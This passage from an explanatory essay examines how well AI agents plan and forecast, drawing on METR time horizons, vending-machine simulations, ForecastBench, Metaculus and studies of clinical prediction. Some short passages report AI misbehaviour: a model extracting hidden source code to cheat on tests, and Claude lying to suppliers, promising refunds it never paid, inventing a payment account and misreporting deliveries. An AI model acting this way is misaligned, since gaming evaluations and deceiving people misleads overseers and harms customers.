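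Researchers have already removed some of these assumptions, at least in games. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, in which players hide their cards. DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Nature* in 2020, was not told how moves change the board, but reached AlphaGo's level by learning to predict what mattered for winning. But both programs could practise millions of times and got the result of each game quickly. A country reforms its pension system perhaps once in a generation and waits decades for the result. Some events may also be impossible to predict.

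Real plans are also far longer than a game of Go. Russell points out that driving to work takes tens of millions of motor control decisions. This sounds exaggerated, but a person has about 600 muscles. If the brain adjusts each of them ten times a second, an hour's drive takes

600 × 10 × 3,600 ≈ 22 million decisions

On the same assumptions, a five-year doctorate takes about a trillion moves, the figure Russell gives. Looking ahead sixty of these moves would cover a hundredth of a second.

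People manage by planning at several levels of abstraction. Someone who decides to do a doctorate thinks about universities and supervisors, and leaves individual finger movements for later. This works because the parts of a life are only weakly connected. In Russell's example, the order in which he will buy milk and butter doesn't affect the paper he is typing, though he has to finish typing before the shops close. A plan with 1,000 steps and two options at each step has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, versions. If it divides into 100 independent parts of ten steps each, the planner has to compare only 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 ten-step sequences.

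AlphaGo doesn't plan like this. Russell recalls that researchers expected a successful Go program to divide the board into loosely connected regions, as people do, and hoped the method would be useful elsewhere. He found AlphaGo "a little bit disappointing" because its design was so similar to Deep Blue's.

Language models have supplied some of the missing levels in a different way. An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a plan in words, breaks it into smaller tasks, carries out one of them, reads the result and revises the plan. Language already contains many of these levels. "Book a flight", for example, stands for hundreds of smaller actions, and a model trained on enough instructions can list roughly what they are. Reading therefore helps with planning, which Russell's argument treats as a separate ability.

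Agents are better at some levels than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working without help, completed 79 percent of its research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. People at OpenAI still choose the research goals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test closer to the top level, in which the research institute METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

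### How small errors add up

A long plan can also fail because one of its many steps goes wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the plan, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99 percent reliability,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a plan of 100 steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time. The chance falls to one half after ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps. At 99.9 percent reliability, the half-way point is 693 steps. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes plans of about ten times the length feasible, which is why a barely noticeable improvement on short tasks can make a large difference on long ones.

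Yann LeCun has used this arithmetic to argue that language models can't work reliably at length, since every token is a chance to go wrong. The argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. If both assumptions held, an agent writing 100,000 tokens would need to average fewer than one fatal error per 144,000 tokens to succeed half the time.

Agents that can test their own work don't fit the second assumption. A programming agent runs its code, sees an error message and tries again. Suppose it gets 1 percent of its steps wrong but finds and repairs nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.1 percent of its steps then leave an unrepaired error, so the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, and it completes 100-step tasks 90 percent of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper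 on the subject, attributes the recent growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, in which case the simple formula is too optimistic. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a long series of easy additions and planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers. The models then made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Self-correction also depends on noticing the error, which is easy when a program crashes but may take months when a business strategy is flawed.

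### METR's time horizons

METR has tried to measure directly how long a task AI agents can manage. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to their success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

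The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values from METR's chart:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

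An agent that fails half the time is not much use for work that nobody checks, so METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon. For Mythos Preview it was about 4 hours, at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If every step had the same small chance of failure, it would be about a third (22 steps compared with 69 in the example above). The real gap is wider partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a machine. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help with only some of its failures.

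Many decisions need far more than 80 percent reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. On the equal-risk assumption, the 99 percent horizon would be 69 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, or 14 minutes instead of 16 hours.

The longest measurements are the least reliable. To find where an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the agent can't do. By January 2026, METR (2026) said it had relatively few such tasks left for the newest models. Its 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

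Cheating made the problem worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures put the 50 percent horizon at about 11 hours, while counting them as successes put it above 270 hours. Excluding them put it at 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

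METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published the results on 20 November. Progress on tasks that a computer can score has not slowed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

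Critics doubt that we can learn much about ordinary work from those tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR had acknowledged in its original tests: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. A general planning a campaign has no computer to score the plan and must deal with opponents, scarce resources and penalties for mistakes.

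In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with records from inside AI companies. He calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR's contractors are new to each project, and Naam accepts that someone who knows a project well might be up to ten times faster. Even allowing for a tenfold difference, the projections are three or four times too long.

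OpenAI's agents are also improving on real tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates, and some failures may reflect unclear instructions. The estimates suggest that agents succeed about half the time on real research tasks that would take a person a few hours, while the equivalent length for METR's tasks is a working week.

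### Running a shop

A business is a harder test of planning, because mistakes cost money and their effects last. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day in rent, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices, none of which is difficult on its own. The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one person who tried the simulation, but some of its runs collapsed. In one, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine, and then treated the business as closed. When the rent charges continued, it tried to report them to the FBI as a crime.

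Andon Labs later released a harder version that covers a full simulated year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, well ahead of earlier models. The company estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it never paid, so a larger profit doesn't always mean better decisions.

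Real customers cause problems that the simulation misses. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. By December the shop was mostly profitable. Anthropic credited better models and ordinary office procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. That winter, however, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running another of these shops to give its stock away.

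Results are weaker still on specialist work. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), agents attempted long professional tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model completed 12 percent of them. Tamindir's Turkish report on the test, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, says each task had an eight-hour limit and every model scored zero in law. In finance, the agents had to find what they needed among thousands of files, and only one model scored above zero. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in biology and cybersecurity. The companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, which gives them a reason to favour tasks that models can't yet do.

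### The optimizer's curse

Choosing a long plan poses a separate problem from carrying it out, and this problem can get worse as the planner considers more possibilities. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described it in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse.

A company might compare several projects that would all in fact break even. Its profit estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of $1 million. If the company compares three projects, the one with the highest estimate will appear to earn $850,000 on average. With ten projects this rises to $1.54 million, and with 100 to about $2.5 million. This happens because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the project whose profit was overestimated most.

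The company in this example is merely disappointed, because all its projects are equally good. But analyzing more projects would make its decisions worse if it also had a familiar project that was certain to earn $1 million. If it compares the familiar project with one untested project that would break even, there is a 16 percent chance that the untested one will look better, so the company earns $840,000 on average. With ten such untested projects, the chance that at least one looks better is 82 percent, and average earnings fall to $180,000. With 100, the company almost always picks a project that earns nothing.

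A machine that searches millions of possible plans is in the same position if its model of the world contains errors. The more plans it examines, the more likely it is to find one that looks excellent only because the model is wrong about it. Errors in the objective cause the same problem. AlphaGo has some protection, because its play-outs follow the true rules of Go and it picks the move it has tried most often, so one estimate that is too high can't decide the game. But Go programs still misjudge some positions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a successor to AlphaGo that plays better than any person. Their program learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgement of stones that form a large ring, and won more than 97 percent of its games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a top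 program in 14 games out of 15. Letting KataGo search further made the attack less successful but did not stop it, because many of the lines it searched ended in positions that it misjudged in the same way.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. If untested projects break even on average, and their true values vary as much as the errors do, the company should halve its estimate for each one. A project that appears to earn $1.5 million is then worth $750,000, and the familiar project is the better choice. To make this correction, a planner has to know how large its errors usually are, which it can learn only by comparing many past estimates with what happened. A government facing its first pandemic in a century doesn't have the record of past estimates that an oil company has after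 drilling hundreds of wells.

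## How far events can be predicted

A planner needs to know how likely each outcome is and how far to trust its own estimates. Researchers can test how well forecasters judge both by asking them for probabilities and comparing these with what happens.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened, with 1 standing for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 90 percent chance of lasting the month, a government a 30 percent chance of falling and a central bank a 60 percent chance of cutting interest rates. The ceasefire lasts, the government survives and the bank leaves rates alone. The forecaster's score is

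[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.15

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Because the score squares each error, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70 percent, and 0.25 if they say 90 percent.

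Some people are consistently good at predicting events. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2 percent each year superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

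### Models against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Mellers advises, compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a constantly renewed set of questions. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in its training text. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from databases, such as whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

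The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024. The newest AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the Institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. On the 57 of the superforecasters' market questions that have resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100 (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*), so their adjusted score is about −0.017.

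In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested the best models on 464 questions and found that they seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench was down to 0.017 points by January 2026. The two best AI entries scored 0.102, which implies about 0.085 for the superforecasters (lower is better). If a forecaster's probabilities were off by the same amount on every question, that amount would be 32 percentage points for the first score and 29 for the second.

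One of those two entries came from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its model searched the web and made eight forecasts for each question, and xAI averaged them. Averaging helps because the penalty grows with the square of the error. If an event happens, forecasts of 60 and 80 percent score 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while their average, 70 percent, scores 0.09. The other entry came from the start-up Cassi AI, whose system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

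Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, ahead of that central estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best of these systems, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate.

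On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Questions included the price of crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters, however. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the start-ups, wrote in Telling the Future that tournament wins like these are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

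Metaculus also runs a stricter contest. In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters, whom it had chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that AI systems also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the AI systems could not see them. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that the site first picked the ten best AI systems on a separate set of questions, which kept their luck on the shared questions from influencing the choice. It then combined each group's forecasts and compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

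score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the AI team gives 70 percent to an event that happens and the professionals give 80 percent, the AI team scores 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −13. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, so the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the AI team did. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25.

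The gap between the AI team and the professionals was even smaller in the summer results, published on 1 December. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gave the AI team a score of −0.26, a difference of about a quarter of one percent (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. These results make that date look reasonable or even a little late.

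AI that only matched the best human forecasters would still be useful to a planner, because planning ahead requires a prediction for every possible course of events considered. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so a government could afford to compare hundreds of options instead of one or two.

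### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, replied to the Institute within weeks. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, argues that the Institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with people it last tested in July 2024. Those people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams consistently do better than individuals and revising forecasts is an essential part of the method. The company also objects that its clients ask about new risks for which there is little data, while one of the market questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

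Good Judgment had a stronger case in April, when superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on ForecastBench's 100-point index, but Cassi's system passed them on 29 June. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The Metaculus contest addresses part of the objection, because its professionals were forecasting at the same time as the AI systems and could discuss the questions. However, they could not revise their forecasts over several months, which Good Judgment thinks superforecasters do especially well.

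A more serious problem is that ForecastBench shows entrants the market's price. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar is roughly a forecast of 36 percent, so an entrant can do well by copying it. When the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Cassi's system compares its forecasts with the market's and reconsiders those that differ a lot. This improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the lead that superforecasters had in January.

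On the index, someone who always said 50 percent would score 50. Dominus calculated that someone who submitted the displayed prices unchanged would score 70.9. The Institute's own runs of standard models scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, so copying the prices would have scored higher. These models lacked the search tools that the best entrants use, so 51.5 is probably a poor guide to how those entrants would score without the prices.

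Dominus then compared 527 entrants with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction is necessary because some entrants will look good by luck. About 90 had results compatible with no advantage at all, and chance would make 2.5 percent of such entrants seem to beat the market:

90 × 0.025 ≈ 2

Exactly two did, Cassi's system and the median superforecaster forecast. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand, and on that basis both beat the market. The argument works better for the superforecasters, because the Institute had singled out Cassi's system for scoring well on largely the same questions. However, the comparison puts everyone at a slight disadvantage, since ForecastBench uses the market price from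 the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price entrants were given.

On market questions, the best AI and the superforecasters therefore both improve by about the same small amount on a market price that already contains a great deal of human judgement. A planner has no such price to start from when nobody is betting on the question.

The Financial Times tested an AI system against the market and superforecasters on predicting the interest-rate decisions of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while market prices implied a chance in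 the low nineties. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but the two forecasts were close, and a single decision is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Some AI companies claim to beat the market with real money. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, grew 6 percent over the summer of 2026, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. A gambler making fair bets until he reached that sum or lost his $35 would succeed about once in 55,000 attempts. Since millions of people use prediction markets, one such win is weak evidence of skill, and we rarely hear about the systems that lost.

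### Questions that take years to answer

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, but many important decisions have effects that last decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. Nobody has tested this properly, because competent AI forecasters are too new for their long-range predictions to have come true or failed.

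Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, tried FutureSearch's system for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). Some philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely Americans were to get half as many by 2040. The system had read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five it answered 7 percent. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed, and that people might not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness. These reasons are sensible, but nobody can score the forecast before 2040, and even then a single outcome won't show whether 7 percent was a better estimate than 20.

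Researchers could shorten the wait by removing all information about recent decades from a model and having it predict them. Removing all of it is hard when models are trained on so much text. Alexander knows of one study that followed forecasts for 25 years, and those forecasts came from people.

### Is there a ceiling?

If the world is largely unpredictable, more intelligence won't produce much better forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the best performance possible, whereas human chess players were far from it. *AI and Its Consequences* disagrees, giving a 60 percent probability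 that AI would outperform most trained people at this by the end of November 2026. In Wilson's summer results, published a day after that deadline, AI tied with a team of professionals. By that measure, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, although the people's lead has almost disappeared.

The limit has a simple mathematical form. If the best probability anyone could give an event is p, then even a forecaster who always gives that probability will have an average Brier score of

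p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

For a fair coin, the probability p is 0.5 and the score is 0.25, no matter how clever the forecaster is. For an event with a 90 percent chance, the score is 0.09. People disagree about how far p would move towards 0 or 1 if the forecaster knew more or reasoned better. A coin already in the air is much more predictable to someone who can measure its spin, so some of what looks like chance is a lack of information.

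Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting will plateau near the human level. His evidence is a 2010 study he co-wrote, which Alexander describes in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). The study compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3 percent smaller for sports and 6 percent smaller for cinema box-office takings. If thousands of motivated bettors could hardly improve on a simple formula, perhaps little more could be predicted.

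Alexander expects AI to go far beyond the best people and puts the odds at about 70 to 30. He replies that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams even and results unpredictable, since nobody would watch a match if everyone knew who would win. The simple film model also used the number of screens each film was on and how often people searched for it, so it could already tell a blockbuster from a small independent film. Geopolitical questions leave much more room for skill. Saying 50 percent every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The markets in the sports study improved on that by 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13 on their questions, which removes about half of the error.

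Nobody knows how much of the other half can be removed. Alexander makes a rough estimate on a scale where 0 is GPT-4's level and 100 is perfection. He puts professional forecasters at about 35 and the best team in the world at 40 to 50. If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves on the best team by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65. Both figures assume another advance as large as a past one, which may not be possible. The second also relies on the team's own generous estimate of its record.

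The AI team's score at Metaculus rose from −20 to −1.25 in about a year and then to −0.26. These results fit both the view that the team has reached a ceiling at the human level and the view that it is about to pass people and keep improving. The change between the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from noise, so another year of results will be much more informative than those two seasons.

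### Why better measurements may not help much

For some systems, scientists know why prediction fails. In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to repeat part of a computer weather simulation by typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer had stored one of them as 0.506127, but the printout showed only 0.506. The two simulations began almost identically but had nothing in common after a couple of simulated months. Systems in which tiny differences grow like this are called chaotic.

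Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the temperature is wrong by 10 degrees. If the instruments are accurate to 0.1 degrees, the error can grow by a factor of 100 first, which takes

2 × log₂(100) ≈ 13.3 days

Instruments ten times as accurate extend this to 2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 19.9 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. A forecast for three months ahead would therefore need instruments more than a hundred billion times as accurate as the original ones. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster than errors in large ones. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days, according to the Hindustan Times. Russell's argument depends on machines having more information than people, but in a chaotic system even an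 enormous amount of extra information can extend predictions very little.

Some things about a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Berlin on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. Likewise, an insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Planners can often work with averages like these.

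It is less clear how well the mathematics applies to politics, where nobody has measured how quickly errors grow. But small causes can have large political effects. George W. Bush became president in 2001 because he officially won Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million. A very good forecaster might have known that the state would be close, but predicting the winner would have required a forecast accurate to within a hundredth of one percent of the vote. Anyone planning American foreign policy in 2000 had to prepare for either candidate winning.

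### Forecasts that affect what happens

The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but people do. If a respected forecaster says that a bank may fail, depositors withdraw their money and make failure more likely. Suppose the bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if nobody says anything, and every percentage point in the published forecast adds 0.8 points to the real chance. A published forecast of 5 percent is then wrong, because it raises the chance to 9 percent. The only accurate forecast is the one that satisfies

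p = 0.05 + 0.8p

which gives p = 0.25. The forecaster would earn a good Brier score over many such banks by saying 25 percent, while making each of them five times as likely to fail. Forecasts can also undermine themselves, as when a warning about an epidemic persuades people to stay at home.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists in many such cases, as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. To find it, a forecaster must know how people will react, which may be harder to predict than the original event. The problem also grows with the forecaster's reputation. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, said in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (The Straits Times) that AI forecasts were probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because some of his customers use them to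 trade.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no scientific method can predict what we will come to know. Anyone who could predict the content of next century's physics would already have that physics. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as to scientists, since neither can work out its own future results in advance.

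The argument still allows some predictions. A forecaster may be able to predict that someone will find a cure or a proof without knowing what it will be, just as METR extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete without knowing how engineers will achieve it. A machine that knew more than people could also predict some of their discoveries, as a teacher can predict what a class will work out next, but it couldn't predict its own. Popper accepted that some social predictions were possible, such as an economist's claim that certain conditions will lead to certain results.

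Forecasters seem to be unusually bad at predicting new knowledge in at least one field, AI. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. That summer they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In September OpenAI announced a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when something is happening for the first time. Some experts told Alexander that the failures might be one large mistake instead of many, since all kinds of AI progress tend to speed up together.

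### What a decision needs to know

In most forecasting tests, the question is whether something will happen, but a decision-maker usually wants to know what would happen under each of her options. A health minister, for example, wants to compare forecasts of next year's flu deaths with and without compulsory vaccination, so a single forecast is of little use to her.

These are conditional forecasts. Prediction markets handle them awkwardly, because every bet has to be refunded if the condition isn't met. AI companies already sell conditional forecasts, but there is much less evidence that these are any good than there is for ordinary forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Experts at the Institute told Alexander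 in November 2026 that AI was probably still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters. The Institute's experts were preparing a new test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the economy is already weak in half of all election years. The opposition wins 80 percent of elections when the economy is weak and 20 percent when it is strong. A recession follows 60 percent of the time after a weak year and 10 percent after a strong one, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are

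recession if the opposition wins: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50 percent

recession if the government wins: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20 percent

Suppose the opposition tends to win elections when a recession is already likely, but the winner has no effect on whether one happens. Recessions would then be more likely after opposition wins, and a voter who wanted to avoid one might wrongly conclude that she should support the government. She needs a causal forecast, which predicts what would change if only the winner changed. Expected utility calculations need causal probabilities too, because the planner is choosing the action rather than observing it.

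Making separate forecasts for weak and strong years solves the problem in this case, because the chance of a recession is then the same whoever wins. Ten such background factors, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Nobody would ask a team of people to forecast them all, but an AI system could do it fairly cheaply. At least one company already does something similar, though Alexander found no studies of how well it works. The method also fails if the list omits an important factor, which is an example of an identification problem.

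Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can see what would have happened under the option that wasn't chosen. A government can't rerun last year's flu season to see what compulsory vaccination would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, play it on many times, then go back and change a single decision to see how often it leads to a different result. They hope that AI systems find causal questions harder than ordinary ones by about the same amount in the game as in the real world. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but Freeciv differs from the real world in that programmers wrote all of its rules.

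## Whether machines already decide better than people

Psychologists began comparing human judgement with mechanical rules long before language models existed. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of using the same facts about a person. In the first, a clinician reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms a judgement. In the second, a clerk puts the facts into a fixed formula that adds points for some and subtracts points for others. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as which students would fail and which prisoners would break parole. The formula did at least as well in all but one.

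*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl (1996), reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in eight, with little difference in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Many of the formulas would fit on an index card, so a machine doesn't need to have read anything to beat an expert at this kind of task.

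Part of the advantage is consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 colleagues who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's own judgements, and it was usually more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. The formula used the same evidence in the same way every time, while people are affected by tiredness, mood and the previous case. Suppose the consistent part of someone's judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and random variation makes up a quarter of the total variation in their judgements. The correlation of their actual judgements is then only

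0.5 × √0.75 ≈ 0.43

Experts also give some facts too much weight. People are good at choosing which facts matter but much worse at combining them. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that even formulas that counted every relevant fact equally tended to beat the experts.

Meehl himself described an exception. A formula may correctly predict, week after week, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. However, experts believe they have found such exceptions far more often than they really have.

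### Judges and bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually has to decide within a day or so whether to release the defendant until trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a computer program on these decisions, using records of 758,027 cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released about 74 percent of the defendants. Of those released, 15 percent later missed a court date, which was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

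The program predicted the same risk from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race or sex. It combined many small decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions), each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tested it on about 200,000 cases it had not trained on. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed court.

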